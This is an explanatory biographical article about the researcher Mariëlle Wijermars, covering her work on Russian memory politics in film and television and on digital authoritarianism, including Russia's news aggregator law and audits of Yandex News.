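# Mariëlle Wijermars: from Russian memory politics to research on digital authoritarianism

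## Career and the Russian setting of her research

Mariëlle Wijermars is a Dutch scholar of Russian politics and media who has been Associate Professor in Internet Governance at Maastricht University since 2026. Internet governance means the rules, institutions and technical arrangements that shape how the internet works and what can circulate on it. Her main subject is digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology and its regulation by authoritarian states to control information and people, and Russia is her main case. According to De Jonge Akademie, the Young Academy of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), her research questions include why some authoritarian states manage to make foreign social media companies censor posts while others fail, and what effect "invisible" censorship has, such as when a state influences search results on a political topic. She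 treats the companies behind search engines and social networks as political actors. KNAW called this approach innovative in *Behavioural Sciences, Social Sciences and Law*, its notice of an award to her.

Before she turned to the internet, Wijermars studied how Russian film and television use history to support or challenge those in power. This doctoral research became the book *Memory Politics in Contemporary Russia* (2019).

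### Posts, fellowships and job titles

According to her Maastricht University staff profile, Mariëlle Wijermars took two master's degrees at the University of Groningen, one in International Relations and International Organisation in 2010 and one in Slavic Languages and Cultures, cum laude, in 2012. She stayed on as a doctoral researcher and received her PhD in 2016. She has also been a visiting researcher in Russia, at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow and Saint Petersburg and at the Russian State University for the Humanities.

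She taught East European Studies at the University of Amsterdam for a year (2016–2017), then moved to the Aleksanteri Institute, the University of Helsinki's centre for research on Russia and Eastern Europe. She first worked on the Russian Media Lab (2017–2018), a project about freedom of speech and critical journalism. A Rubicon fellowship from the Dutch Research Council then paid for her own project, *Selling Censorship* (2018–2019), on how Russian politicians and media justify control of the internet.

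Wijermars became interested in algorithms during these Helsinki years. In 2018, while she was also a visiting fellow at the Hans Bredow Institute in Hamburg, she told World Policy Journal that her interest began with a dispute over Yandex News, Russia's largest automated news page. During nationwide anti-corruption protests in March 2017, Russian internet users noticed that its front page didn't mention the protests and accused the company of censorship. Yandex replied that it had no editors who could have removed the story, and that the gap came from a new law. Wijermars wanted to know how a law could have caused it, and with Jing Zeng and Cornelius Puschmann she began to collect the front pages of such services around the 2018 presidential election.

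She joined Maastricht's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in 2019. Until 2022 she kept a non-resident post at the Aleksanteri Institute, where she led *Sustainable Journalism for the Algorithmic Future* (2020–2022), a project on how Russian newsrooms adopted digital technology and how Yandex affected the supply of news. She returned to Helsinki for the 2022–2023 academic year as a fellow of the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies. Since 2024 she has led the work on Russia in a European Union research project about information control across borders.

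Her first post at Maastricht University appears under two titles. *Platform power and authoritarian information control in Russia*, a project page of the German Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), lists her as Assistant Professor in Cyber-Security and Politics, a title the university still used in 2024. By 2025, Internet Policy Review's *Mariëlle Wijermars* gave her title as Assistant Professor in Internet Governance, which the university now uses for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The newer title probably describes her work better, since her publications from those years deal mostly with censorship, platforms and political argument, and much less with hacking or network defence. In August 2026 the university described her research in terms of democratisation and autocratisation; by October the emphasis had shifted to how states handle their dependence on information systems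 that cross their borders.

Her faculty gave her its Valorisation Prize in 2022 for her public commentary on Russia's war against Ukraine. She then won two research prizes, a KNAW Early Career Award of 15,000 euros (Observant, *Two UM researchers receive KNAW Early Career Award*, 2023) and the University Fund Limburg's Young Talent and Innovation Award in 2024. The Young Academy (2025) announced her as one of ten new members, and her five-year term began that April.

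### From television to the internet

In Vladimir Putin's first years as president, controlling the news meant controlling television, and the Kremlin brought the largest independent channels under its authority in the early 2000s, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Internet and media repression in Russia*. Some independent outlets with smaller audiences, such as the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, carried on, as did the internet. In December 1999, days before he became acting president, Putin had met representatives of the internet industry. They left with the promise of a decade of free development, according to Gritsenko, Kopotev and Wijermars (2021) in *Digital Russia Studies*.

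That freedom had limits. From 1995 Russian telecom operators had to install equipment that let the security service, the FSB, monitor traffic, and the human rights association Agora counted 43 cases of harassment and prosecution over online expression between 2008 and 2010, including two murders. Still, most people could write what they liked online, and the daily internet audience grew from 3 million in 2003 to 32 million in 2011, according to Lonkila, Shpakovskaya and Torchinsky (2020). During the 2011 parliamentary elections, voters filmed ballot fraud and spread the footage on social media. On 10 December tens of thousands of people gathered on Bolotnaya Square in Moscow, and protests continued, with interruptions, into 2013.

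The government responded with a series of laws. The "blacklist law" of 2012 created a register of banned websites and let state bodies have sites blocked without a court order. Its stated targets were child pornography, drugs and the encouragement of suicide, but it was loosely worded. A law of December 2013 let the Prosecutor General order the emergency blocking of sites that called for unauthorised protests, and in March 2014 the authorities blocked three popular opposition sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The "bloggers' law", passed later that year, required anyone with more than 3,000 daily visitors to register with the state. Its effect is unclear. Wijermars (2021), in *The Digitalization of Russian Politics and Political Participation*, notes that the authorities blocked no blogs and imposed no fines under it before parliament repealed it in 2017. She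 also cites the legal scholar Oleg Soldatov, who thinks the mere existence of a public list must have made some popular writers hesitate before criticising the government.

Lonkila and colleagues call all this an "occupation" of Runet and see it as a co-ordinated reaction to the protests. Some of their evidence is strong, such as Agora's count of proposals to regulate the internet, which rose from five in 2011 to 49 in 2012. The timing of other measures fits less well. Most kinds of pressure in Agora's figures had already risen steeply between 2010 and 2011, and the first mass rally took place only in December 2011, so the protests can hardly explain most of that rise. Some of the ideas were also older. In 2008, a member of the upper house had proposed that busy websites should register as media outlets. A more cautious reading is that the protests gave political backing to plans that officials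 and legislators already had.

Roskomnadzor, the state regulator of media and communications, carries out much of this policy. It answers to the communications ministry, licenses internet providers and monitors online content. Like the courts, it can decide that a website should be blocked. It also registers news outlets, and registered outlets are subject to media law. Wijermars told World Policy Journal that an independent online outlet may find it very difficult or even impossible to register. She added that some registered outlets are loyal to the Kremlin while others are quite critical.

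A blocked website can reappear at another address within hours, and by then readers have often shared its articles elsewhere. In the 2018 interview, Wijermars described a second strategy that had developed alongside blocking, in which the state tries to influence which stories people come across in the first place. This made Yandex important. The Russian technology company's search engine held about half of the Russian market in 2021, with Google as its main rival. Yandex also ran Yandex News, an aggregator that collected links to other outlets' stories and ranked them by algorithm. Many Russians first saw the news there, often because the headlines appeared on the page where they opened their email. If stories from some outlets vanish from such a page, few readers will notice, and the rest will have no reason to look for them elsewhere.

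Yandex was open to pressure in a way that a foreign company was not, because its business was in Russia, even though its parent company was registered in the Netherlands. In 2019 it changed its corporate governance to accommodate the government and prevent a bill that would have limited foreign ownership of large internet companies. Gritsenko, Kopotev and Wijermars cite the episode as a sign of how far state influence over the industry had spread by then.

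### The edited books and the people she works with

Wijermars's first large publication on these questions was *Freedom of Expression in Russia's New Mediasphere* (Wijermars and Lehtisaari 2020), a twelve-chapter volume on Russian online media that she edited with Katja Lehtisaari, a media scholar at Helsinki. Its starting point is that the state was tightening its hold on both the internet and older media even as the internet, because it crosses borders, kept offering new ways to publish and read dissenting opinions. Several contributors examine plain repression, among them Freek van der Vet, who writes about the criminal prosecution of social media users. The volume also considers subtler matters, such as how far traditional media borrow the formats and style of independent outlets, which can hide how little free expression they allow. One reviewer, Olena Nedozhogina, concluded from the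 book that Russian media control "cannot be reduced to simple state-controlled censorship", which is a fair summary of the chapters' common theme.

*The Palgrave Handbook of Digital Russia Studies* (2021) is a bigger work, with 32 chapters, and does more to set an agenda for the field. Wijermars edited it with Daria Gritsenko, of Helsinki's centre for Russian and East European studies, and Mikhail Kopotev, a corpus linguist, who studies language through large collections of text. The title refers both to the study of "digital Russia", a society that technology is changing, and to a digital form of Russia studies that uses computational methods and online sources. The editors argue that the two belong together and that area studies, which researches one region across disciplines, suits the job because digital technology spreads everywhere but its effects in a country depend on that country's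 politics, language and institutions. One of their examples is 5G, the mobile network standard. Russia fell behind because its Security Council, among others, resisted civilian use of the radio frequencies that the European Union had earmarked for 5G, which the Russian military and security services were already using.

The editors also warn against saying that the Russian internet simply went from free to unfree. Their best counterexample is Navalny, whose foundation accused Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev of corruption in a 2017 video. The video had 32.8 million views by December 2019 and set off the largest protests in five years. Yet Wijermars's own chapter in the book is more pessimistic. She accepts that digital tools created real opportunities for opposition campaigns, but concludes that official tools for political participation often strengthen state control. One example is the 2019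 Moscow city election, in which three districts tried out online voting. In one of them, an independent candidate who was ahead on paper ballots lost by 84 votes once the online votes were added. She does not call this fraud. One possibility she raises is that online voting lets managers watch how state employees vote, but she says the question needs more research.

Wijermars went beyond Russia in a special issue of the journal *New Media & Society*, which she edited with three colleagues. It grew out of three workshops on algorithmic governance, the use of computer systems to steer or sort people and to make decisions about them. In the introduction, *Algorithms, contexts, governance*, Gritsenko, Markham and colleagues (2022) complain that scholars keep repeating that context matters without showing how. They propose to look at who designs a system, what other machines it depends on, the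 society and economy around it, and what people believe it does. The eight papers include one on a health app that a Canadian team trained on recordings of Mexican babies and tested in Nigeria. The workshops had promised a "comparative agenda", but the editors hold that people produce context anew on each occasion. If so, it is hard to see how to compare one country with another, and the introduction does not resolve this.

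In a paper for the issue, Wijermars and Mykola Makhortykh compared European Union policy documents on online disinformation with those on financial technology, and found that officials imagined the effects of algorithms quite differently in the two fields. Makhortykh has been her most frequent collaborator on algorithms. The two also studied how people in Eastern Europe discuss automated news recommendation, and whether the "filter bubbles" that critics of such systems fear might sometimes protect access to information. Aleksandra Urman worked with them on search engines, including an audit of Google and Yandex before the 2021 Russian elections, and Olga Dovbysh worked with them on news algorithms.

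Wijermars also works with Liudmila Sivetc, who studies internet infrastructure and wrote the chapter on website blacklisting in the 2020 volume. *The Vulnerabilities of Trusted Notifier-Models in Russia* (Sivetc and Wijermars, 2021) examines Netoscope, a Russian scheme in which approved organisations report harmful websites to the bodies that manage domain names. With Tetyana Lokot, of Dublin City University, Wijermars writes about platforms and internet freedom. They have asked whether the messaging service Telegram deserves its reputation as a defender of freedom in authoritarian states, and in 2023 they wrote about the politics of the annual rankings that score countries on how free their internet is.

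## Memory politics on Russian television and film

In *Memory Politics in Contemporary Russia*, Wijermars asks how people in Putin's Russia used the past to claim or contest political legitimacy, and who besides the Kremlin did so. The book grew out of her doctoral thesis, and Routledge published it open access in July 2018, with a 2019 copyright date. It covers the years from 2000, when Putin first became president, to 2012, when he returned for a third term.

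Memory politics is the use of a society's shared past to claim legitimacy or to discredit opponents. Earlier studies of it in Russia had mostly looked at what the state did, and Wijermars thought they left the impression that nobody there had objected. Her own research includes the Russian Orthodox Church, the filmmaker Nikita Mikhalkov, radical thinkers such as Aleksandr Dugin, and directors who disliked the official version of history. She counts everyone outside the formal structures of government as a "non-state actor", even people close to the Kremlin, and some of her conclusions depend on this definition.

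Her opening example is a granite obelisk beside the Kremlin walls. The tsarist state put it up in 1914 to mark 300 years of the Romanov dynasty. In 1918 the new socialist state replaced the tsars' names with those of revolutionaries and philosophers, among them Karl Marx and Thomas More. In 2013 the authorities restored the tsars' names, and Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Church, said that this corrected a historical injustice. Wijermars finds that in much of the official memory politics she studies, officials likewise present something new as the repair of a tradition that others had broken.

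### Cultural memory and remediation

The book is based on two concepts. Cultural memory is a society's shared picture of its past, carried by films, books, monuments and rituals. Jan and Aleida Assmann, the German scholars who developed the idea, distinguish it from the memories people pass on in conversation, which last about eighty years, or three generations. The seventeenth century is too distant for that, so what Russians "remember" of it comes from schoolbooks, statues and operas. Aleida Assmann also separates the canon, the memories in circulation at a given moment, from the archive, the memories a society has kept but no longer uses. Wijermars examines who brings historical figures back from the archive and how their image changes in the process.

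Remediation is the reuse of older images and stories about the past in later media works. Astrid Erll and Ann Rigney took the term from research on new media and applied it to memory. They argue that every version of the past borrows from earlier ones, even when a director wants viewers to feel they are seeing history directly. Wijermars uses the word both for retelling a known story to a new audience and for cutting existing pictures or footage into a new production.

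Repetition makes a historical figure familiar enough for politicians to invoke him in a single sentence, but older associations remain. A government that reminds Russians of a seventeenth-century crisis also reminds them of Pushkin's play about it, in which the tsar's right to the throne is doubtful. Critics can use these associations, which is why Wijermars thinks the memories most useful to a regime are also the easiest to turn against it.

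### How she studied the productions

Wijermars presents four long case studies and a short one. In each long case she traces the history of a figure or period, looks at who promoted it after 2000, and closely analyses film and television productions, including their dialogue, editing, music, financing and reception. She chose productions that were expensive, involved important people or attracted a lot of attention. Her other sources include decrees, newspapers, radio transcripts and online forums, where she looked for viewers' reactions.

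She also interviewed people in Moscow in late 2014 and early 2015 about how the state influenced film and television. The book identifies them only by letters. One said a director lost his invitation to the Moscow Film Festival because his name appeared on a petition against Mikhalkov, who ran the festival. The director said he had never signed the petition.

Television was the obvious place to study Russian memory politics, because most Russians got their news from it. In a 2012 survey by the Levada Centre, a Russian polling organisation, 71 per cent of respondents named state channels as their main source of news, and 15 per cent named the internet. The state rarely had to commission historical films directly. Wijermars draws here on Jasmijn van Gorp, who counted eleven Russian films about the Second World War between 2001 and 2005, seven of them with state support. The culture ministry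 advertised a commission for such a film in 2004, without result. Van Gorp concluded that the prospect of a subsidy alone worked as an indirect commission.

All four main cases come from before the 1917 revolution. Wijermars left out Stalin and the Second World War partly because she thought other scholars had overstated their importance in these years. The political scientist Graeme Gill had written that the pre-Soviet past was not a major source of political symbols, but her cases show that politicians used it often. The cases can't show how much the pre-Soviet past mattered compared with the Soviet past, because she picked them for their prominence and has no Soviet case to compare them with.

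### Petr Stolypin

Petr Stolypin served Tsar Nicholas II as minister of the interior and then as prime minister from 1906. He encouraged peasants to leave the village commune and farm their own land, and he set up field courts-martial to try revolutionaries after the 1905 uprising. An opponent in the Duma, the Russian parliament, called the hangman's noose "Stolypin's necktie". In 1911 Dmitrii Bogrov, a revolutionary who also worked for the secret police, shot Stolypin in a Kiev theatre. Lenin called him the hangman-in-chief, and Soviet schools taught much the same.

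In the late 1980s Stolypin's admirers reversed this verdict, saying that his reforms would have prevented the revolution if he had lived. The public took little notice. When the Levada Centre asked people to name the most outstanding figures of all time, fewer than 1 per cent named him in 1989. The figure reached 8 per cent in 1994, fell back to 1 per cent in 1999 and stood at 4 per cent in 2008.

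Even so, in December 2012 Putin and Dmitry Medvedev, by then prime minister, unveiled a 4.6-metre bronze statue of Stolypin near the seat of government in Moscow. Private enthusiasts had done much of the early work. The historian Pavel Pozhigailo founded a fund to study Stolypin's legacy in 2001, and another group launched a Stolypin prize for farming a year later. The government endorsed an anniversary programme in 2006 but did not pay for it. It created a Stolypin medal in 2008, and in 2010 Medvedev signed the decree for a commemorative year in 2012. Putin chaired the committee and urged ministers to give part of their salaries towards the statue. Pozhigailo said that more than 1,500 people had contributed without any publicity campaign, and took this as proof of popular affection for Stolypin. Wijermars doubts this, since the main news outlets had all reported Putin's appeal.

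In 2006 NTV, a television channel loyal to the state, broadcast *The Undrawn Lessons*, a fourteen-episode series and the first drama with Stolypin as its hero. The director, Iurii Kuzin, portrays him as a fearless statesman and gentle father whom everyone else obstructs. The Duma blocks his reforms, terrorists plan their attacks in Berlin, Zurich and Paris with foreign money, and Freemasons inside the government arrange his murder. Peaceful protests had recently brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine, and a Russian law of January 2006 had just made most non-governmental organisations register again and disclose their funding. Wijermars expects that viewers would have connected the plot with these events, though she admits it is hard to prove that the makers intended this.

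Her best evidence is a speech in the third episode. She traced its lines to addresses that Stolypin gave in 1907 and 1908 and found that the writers had rearranged them, so that a passage about farmers' property rights seems to concern enemies abroad. She could not find in his speeches a remark that Russia's path differs from that of "Western democracies", though he had expressed a similar view. But the production was hardly disciplined propaganda. The scriptwriter, Eduard Volodarskii, publicly disowned it because of its antisemitism and said that Kuzin had rewritten his work without consulting him. Kuzin denied shutting him out but did not answer the charge of antisemitism.

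In **The Name Is Russia** (2008), a contest on the state channel Rossiia, viewers voted for the greatest Russian of all time. Mikhalkov, an Academy Award winner and a friend of Putin, argued for Stolypin and chaired the jury. The producers introduced Stolypin with slow-motion scenes from the 2006 series, so his public image now came from a drama most people had probably missed. Pozhigailo's fund helped make the programme. Mikhalkov compared the disorder of the 1900s with that of the 1990s, and the host mentioned, for no obvious reason, that Putin had once worked in Dresden, Stolypin's birthplace.

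Stolypin came second, behind the medieval prince Aleksandr Nevskii and ahead of Stalin. The ranking is weak evidence of his popularity. Wijermars cites the researcher Liubov Borusiak, who showed that the producers threw out many votes for Stalin, blaming hackers. Another critic noted that Nevskii had the first episode and Stolypin the last, the two episodes viewers were most likely to remember.

Mikhalkov directed and narrated the documentary *A Shot at Russia* (2012), which the state channel Rossiia 1 showed in prime time on the birthday of its subject, the former prime minister Stolypin, a few months after mass protests in Moscow. The actor from the 2006 series plays Stolypin again, but silently, while Mikhalkov delivers shortened and edited versions of the speeches. The film leaves out the Freemasons who appeared in the series, but it still portrays the opposition as taking money from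 abroad and having no plan for Russia. In an article that year Mikhalkov mocked the leaders of the Moscow protests as a "cashmere opposition", and when an interviewer asked, he named Putin as the leader closest to Stolypin. Wijermars reads the film as a warning not to challenge Putin and as an advertisement for Mikhalkov's own programme of "enlightened conservatism", which overlapped with the government's views without matching them entirely.

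### Stability "Stolypin-style"

Wijermars (2015), in *The Making of a Political Myth*, explains why Stolypin suited the Kremlin around 2011 by comparing him with the historical parallel that Putin's government had favoured before. In Putin's first two terms, it likened the 1990s to the Time of Troubles, the years of famine, civil war and Polish occupation in the early seventeenth century. That story was post-revolutionary and helped Putin consolidate power by presenting him as the leader who had ended the chaos. The Stolypin story is pre-revolutionary. In it, Russia is growing stronger but its opponents at home could still destroy everything, as they did after Stolypin's death, which gave Putin a reason to stay in power.

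The political use of Stolypin changed within a few years. In a 2008 speech about individual rights, then-president Medvedev quoted him on the need to create citizens. In April 2011 Putin told the Duma that Russia needed a decade of calm development, echoing Stolypin's request for twenty years of peace. Later that year Putin adapted Stolypin's best-known line for an audience of investors: "We do not need great upheavals, we need a great Russia". Wijermars calls this mixture of reform from above and pressure on the opposition "stability Stolypin-style", a phrase she borrows from the commentator Vladimir Nadein.

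Wijermars further suggests that the regime had correctly foreseen a challenge from within, but the timing can be explained without this. Medvedev signed the decree in May 2010, well before the protests, and the 150th anniversary of Stolypin's birth would have fallen in 2012 whatever the Kremlin feared. The protests probably explain the tone of Mikhalkov's film better than they explain the decision to celebrate. The article doesn't show that the campaign persuaded anyone, and Wijermars leaves that open.

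In the book, Wijermars makes the bolder claim that television shaped this image of Stolypin and the government then adopted it. Some evidence supports this. In 2009 the anthropologist Caroline Humphrey still thought that comparisons between Stolypin and Putin had died away, and Putin's frequent symbolic references came after the television contest. But Putin had quoted Stolypin as early as 2000, and the government created the medal when online voting for the contest had only just begun. Wijermars knows this and replies that the medal was tied to specific policy areas and not aimed at the wider public.

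The harder problem is deciding who counts as an outsider, since Pozhigailo held a senior post in the culture ministry from 2006 to 2008, and Mikhalkov was a friend of Putin and had the resources of state television. The case is good evidence that no central plan produced the cult of Stolypin, but weaker evidence that the state followed society's lead.

### Official memory and dissent in the other cases

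Aleksandr Nevskii, a prince of Novgorod, defeated the Swedes in 1240 and the knights of the Livonian Order in 1242. His chief promoters were the Church, which venerates him as a saint, and the foreign ministry, which liked a ruler who had resisted the West and come to terms with the Mongols. This promotion was mostly official memory politics, but it did not always work. The state subsidised the film *Aleksandr: The Neva Battle* (2008), which cost eight million dollars but earned 2.9 million in Russian cinemas. On *The Name Is Russia*, Kirill, who was about to become patriarch, presented Nevskii as a saint above all. Nevskii won, but the other panellists kept returning to the military commander of Soviet tradition, whom Sergei Eisenstein's film of 1938 had made famous.

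Both the Russian government and its critics have drawn on the memory of the Time of Troubles. The government established a Day of National Unity on 4 November to recall the liberation of Moscow from the Poles in 1612, and television marked the holiday with documentaries. By 2012 only a small share of Russians could name it correctly, and nationalist marches had given it a bad reputation. Vladimir Mirzoev's film *Boris Godunov* (2011) uses the same period to challenge the official story. His actors wear business suits and speak Pushkin's lines among the skyscrapers of present-day Moscow, which Wijermars takes as a denial that Putin had ended the troubles. Mirzoev said he had not meant to make a political satire. The sponsor insisted on anonymity, and only one cinema, in a Moscow suburb, showed the film. State television broadcast it in 2013, just after midnight and with a panel discussion,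 and anyone could find it online.

Ivan the Terrible, the sixteenth-century tsar, created the oprichnina, a separate domain whose guards terrorised his enemies. The dissenters in this case are ultranationalists and Orthodox fundamentalists, who use Ivan's memory to argue for a form of state quite different from Putin's. Wijermars compares their ideas with two screen productions from 2009, *Ivan the Terrible* and *Tsar*. The main issue is whether a state may use violence against its own people. The chapter shows that not everyone who rejected the Kremlin's version of history was a liberal.

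*The Trial of Time* (2010) was a popular and controversial talk show in which political opponents argued about Russian history. It was cancelled, then returned in 2011 as *The Historical Trial*. Wijermars uses the public debate about the show to examine how the state, broadcasters and viewers affect one another. The show falls between official memory politics and dissent because it aired rival accounts of the past on national television.

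### What the thesis concluded

*Memory politics in contemporary Russia* (Wijermars, 2016) summarizes its argument in seven propositions. The central one is that the state's memory politics was pragmatic and adaptive, and at times reactive, because the state took over initiatives that others had started. A study of the government alone will therefore miss or undervalue the challenges to it. Wijermars also holds that the government depended on film and television to reach a wide audience, but controlled them only indirectly, through self-censorship and financial incentives.

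Another proposition is that a memory's usefulness to politicians depends largely on a rich history of remediation. Stolypin fits this poorly, since few films had been made about him and he had a bad reputation. The book treats him as an exception, explaining that stories about the last Romanovs and the police hunt for terrorists had already made his period popular on screen. That is plausible, but it makes the proposition much less strict, because most periods of Russian history have appeared on screen at some point. The Stolypin case suggests that producers with enough airtime can build up the missing stock of images in about six years.

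Wijermars ended her study in 2012 because she saw Putin's return as a turning point. Afterwards the government relied more heavily on the memory of the Second World War, especially in the conflict with Ukraine, and defined the nation in more ethnic terms. There was also less room for dissenting films. Andrei Zviagintsev's *Leviathan* (2014), about official corruption, had shown that a critical film could still get state funding, but the culture minister, Vladimir Medinskii, then made clear that the state would no longer pay for "anti-Russian" films. In 2015 experts at a Moscow conference complained that Mirzoev's *Boris Godunov* had strayed too far from Pushkin. They rejected censorship, but advised the ministry to finance only productions that did not "destroy tradition".

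## The news aggregator law and the Telegram ban

Wijermars used her Rubicon grant for two studies of Russian internet policy. In one, she examined a law that changed which outlets appeared on the front page of Yandex News. In the other, she studied how politicians and journalists justified the 2018 ban on the messaging service Telegram.

### What law 208-FZ requires

Members of the Duma introduced the aggregator bill in February 2016. They argued that aggregators needed stricter rules because they had large audiences and could influence opinion, The Moscow Times (2016) reported. Their first version would have made aggregators liable for everything they displayed. According to Fortune (2016), Yandex replied that it would probably have to close Yandex News, because nobody could check that much material in advance. The legislators then added an exemption, which Wijermars's argument is mostly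 about.

Law 208-FZ came into force on 1 January 2017 and covers aggregators with more than one million daily users. Yandex News had about six million, and Mail.ru and Rambler were also above the threshold, but Google News had too few Russian readers to be covered. Richter (2016), in *New Aggregators restricted in picking news*, explains that the owner of such a service is responsible for the accuracy of content "essential for the public", unless the service reproduces word for word what a registered outlet has published. The owner must also store every news item for six months, along with its source and how long it stayed on display, and give Roskomnadzor access to these records.

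Roskomnadzor can order an aggregator to delete unverified reports from unregistered sources. A company that is slow to comply risks a fine of between 600,000 and 1 million rubles, according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019). One such fine would have been small for Yandex, which had revenue of 60 billion rubles in 2015, according to Daucé and Loveluck's *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (2021). But an aggregator displays thousands of stories, and each one carries the risk of a fine. Artyom Kozlyuk, head of the internet watchdog Roskomsvoboda, said in The Moscow Times' *How a New Law Is Making It Difficult for Russia's Aggregators* (2017) that the alternative to complying was "constant checks and millions of rubles in fines".

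Suppose that Meduza, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia without Russian registration, correctly reports that a minister owns a hidden villa, while a registered newspaper wrongly reports that he doesn't. Yandex takes no legal risk if Yandex News links to the newspaper's false story, but it does if it links to Meduza's true one, because it has to vouch for the facts and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, decides whether they count as verified. Checking Meduza's stories one by one would cost money and Roskomnadzor would still have the final say, so the sensible business decision is to drop Meduza altogether, even if no official asks for any particular story to be removed.

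Yandex made this decision before the law took effect. In October 2016 it told its roughly 7,000 partner media outlets that those without proof of registration by the New Year would no longer appear in the "top five", the short list of headlines above the search box on its home page. They would also leave the main pages of Yandex News but remain in its search results, according to Global Voices' *Russian Search Engine Will Only List Top News Stories from State-Registered Media* (2016). Tatyana Isayeva, who had run Yandex News since 2012, resigned over the law.

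In *Russia's law 'On News Aggregators'* (2021), Wijermars calls this a mechanism of indirect media control. The state already decided which outlets could register, and the law extended the effect of that decision to news aggregators. She sets out five ways the mechanism can affect media pluralism, all connected with the aggregator's role as an algorithmic gatekeeper, a service whose ranking determines which news people are likely to see and which websites get visitors. Daucé and Loveluck cite her on one consequence, that outlets without this traffic also lose advertising income and find it harder to survive. She argues more broadly that Russian regulation was diversifying, from controlling content and its producers towards governing the algorithms that distribute it.

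### What happened to the front page

The gap in Yandex's coverage of the March 2017 protests, which first drew Wijermars to the subject, was an early sign of the law's effect. More than 60,000 people had joined rallies in 82 cities. Yandex's algorithm ranked stories partly by how often other outlets cited them, and state media had largely ignored the protests or called them "unsanctioned meetings". Four experts, two of them former Yandex employees, told The Moscow Times that the company's explanation was credible but incomplete. The law had removed outlets that would have covered the protests, but Yandex's coverage also depended on what the remaining outlets chose to report.

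Registration also let in new material, because government portals could register as media. Yandex News listed about 551 official sources. Relying on registered outlets also does not prevent manipulation of the algorithm, which the mayor's office was already exploiting during the 2014 Moscow elections, before the law. A city-owned company sent out flattering news, publishers rewrote it so that the software wouldn't recognise duplicates, and dozens of obscure local websites carried it into the top results.

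Wijermars planned to isolate the law's effect by comparing Yandex News with the Russian edition of Google News, which was below the threshold and so unregulated. She told World Policy Journal in 2018 that the law appeared "quite effective" in pushing out unregistered outlets, but her research was still in progress.

Eight years later, Simonov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) provided much stronger evidence in *Platform Power in News Aggregation*. They combined archived Yandex front pages with 12.3 million articles and traffic data for the outlets that published them, and found that Yandex halved its references to independent outlets after the law. The Harriman Institute's announcement of an earlier talk by Simonov, *Platform Power of News Aggregators* (2025), reports that across 50 major outlets between 2013 and 2018, the independent share fell from 20 to 10 per cent and references to government-controlled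 media increased.

The economists also estimated that an outlet holding the whole top-five block for a day would gain about 380,000 visitors. If the effect is proportional, one of the five places would bring about 76,000. For the outlets in the sample, a full block would have raised daily traffic by between 23 and 1,000 per cent, so smaller outlets had far more to lose. SITE's *Platform power in news aggregation* (2026), a seminar abstract for the same study, reports that the change redistributed up to 27 per cent of traffic across outlets.

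These results support Wijermars's account of the incentive, but she writes about unregistered outlets, while the economists write about independent ones, some of which were registered. These registered outlets probably account for much of the remaining 10 per cent. If Yandex also demoted registered critics, the law can't be the whole explanation, because linking to them carried no legal risk.

Yandex's market share did not fall, and visitors were as likely as before to follow its links. In 2018, Wijermars had likewise seen no apparent drop in page views in the company's own statistics, and she thought users simply hadn't noticed the change. The later data fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that users noticed and didn't mind. Isayeva had said that the law made the service "useless". That may have been true for someone who wanted to compare accounts of the news, but most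 visitors kept using it.

The outlets that lost their places began publishing longer articles and stopped writing headlines to suit the algorithm. This isn't obviously bad for journalism, and Meduza promoted its traffic to advertisers as "certified organic". But Meduza had built its own readership through direct visits and social media, which would be much harder for a small regional newsroom.

### Fourteen outlets

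Françoise Daucé and Benjamin Loveluck, two researchers in Paris, did an algorithm audit, a test that records what a system returns under controlled conditions. Throughout June 2020, their program collected the top stories from Yandex's home page every two hours. The server was in France, so they periodically checked that a user in Russia saw the same headlines. They gathered 3,011 references, all from just 14 outlets, although Yandex listed 7,107 sources in its public database. They later extended the collection to December and found no other outlets.

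The state news agency RIA Novosti came first with 494 references in June. The five outlets listed as state-owned in the researchers' table had 1,111 together, a little over a third. Most of the others belonged to businessmen loyal to the government, though the list included the business newspapers *Kommersant* and *Vedomosti*, which had once been considered liberal. For comparison, an American study of Google's "Top Stories" found that 20 sources supplied over half of the articles, but more than 650 others appeared at least once.

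Law 208-FZ explains why Meduza was missing from this list. It doesn't explain why there were only 14 names, since the exemption covers every registered outlet in the country. One possible cause is the algorithm's preference for sources that other media cite. In June 2020 the list was fairly close to an independent ranking of the most cited Russian media, which supports that explanation. Direct political pressure is another possibility, though Daucé and Loveluck say they could not demonstrate outright censorship. Yandex didn't disclose how much weight it gave each source. The audit has no figures from before 2017, so it can't show how much the law had narrowed the page by 2020.

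The exemption protected Yandex from legal liability but not from political pressure. In August 2019 *Kommersant* reported that a Duma deputy had proposed banning some older vehicles. Hundreds of outlets repeated the story, many readers thought it meant private cars, and it stayed at the top of Yandex News after the deputy explained that she meant only commercial vehicles. Yandex answered that it had used only licensed media and had changed nothing, as the law required. The speaker of the Duma nevertheless saw a possible "element of foreign interference", and deputies of the ruling party said they would now support the foreign-ownership bill that Yandex changed its governance to prevent. Wijermars's model of legal risk leaves out this kind of threat, which probably mattered far more to Yandex than any fine under the law.

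### Yandex Zen and the newsrooms

Wijermars later studied Yandex.Zen, a part of Yandex that the registration rule affected less directly. Zen recommended articles to users based on their interests, and in 2017 The Moscow Times had mentioned it as a way for readers to stay with sources they trusted. Dovbysh, Wijermars and Makhortykh (2022) examined Zen and "Nirvana", its programme for prioritising selected content, in *How to Reach Nirvana*. They read the platform's rules, interviewed people about the relationship between Yandex and the media, and audited how Zen redistributed journalistic articles.

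They found that the platform discouraged regional and negative content. News about crime, corruption and failing public services is negative and often local, so editors who want readers from Zen have a reason to publish less of it. The researchers conclude that this may depoliticise the news, though an incentive to avoid a subject does not prove that newsrooms dropped it. The study still adds a point that the analysis of law 208-FZ could not, which is that a platform's own rules on what to promote can narrow the news without any list of approved outlets.

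The consequences of relying on registered sources became clear when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 27 February 2022 the journalist Tonya Samsonova read in the *Financial Times* that Putin had put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. On Yandex's home page she found a headline from the state agency TASS about the army's "deterrent forces", which was accurate but did not mention nuclear weapons. In Meduza's *Toxic assets* (2022), Samsonova said that if this was what her father read, she could not convince him of anything.

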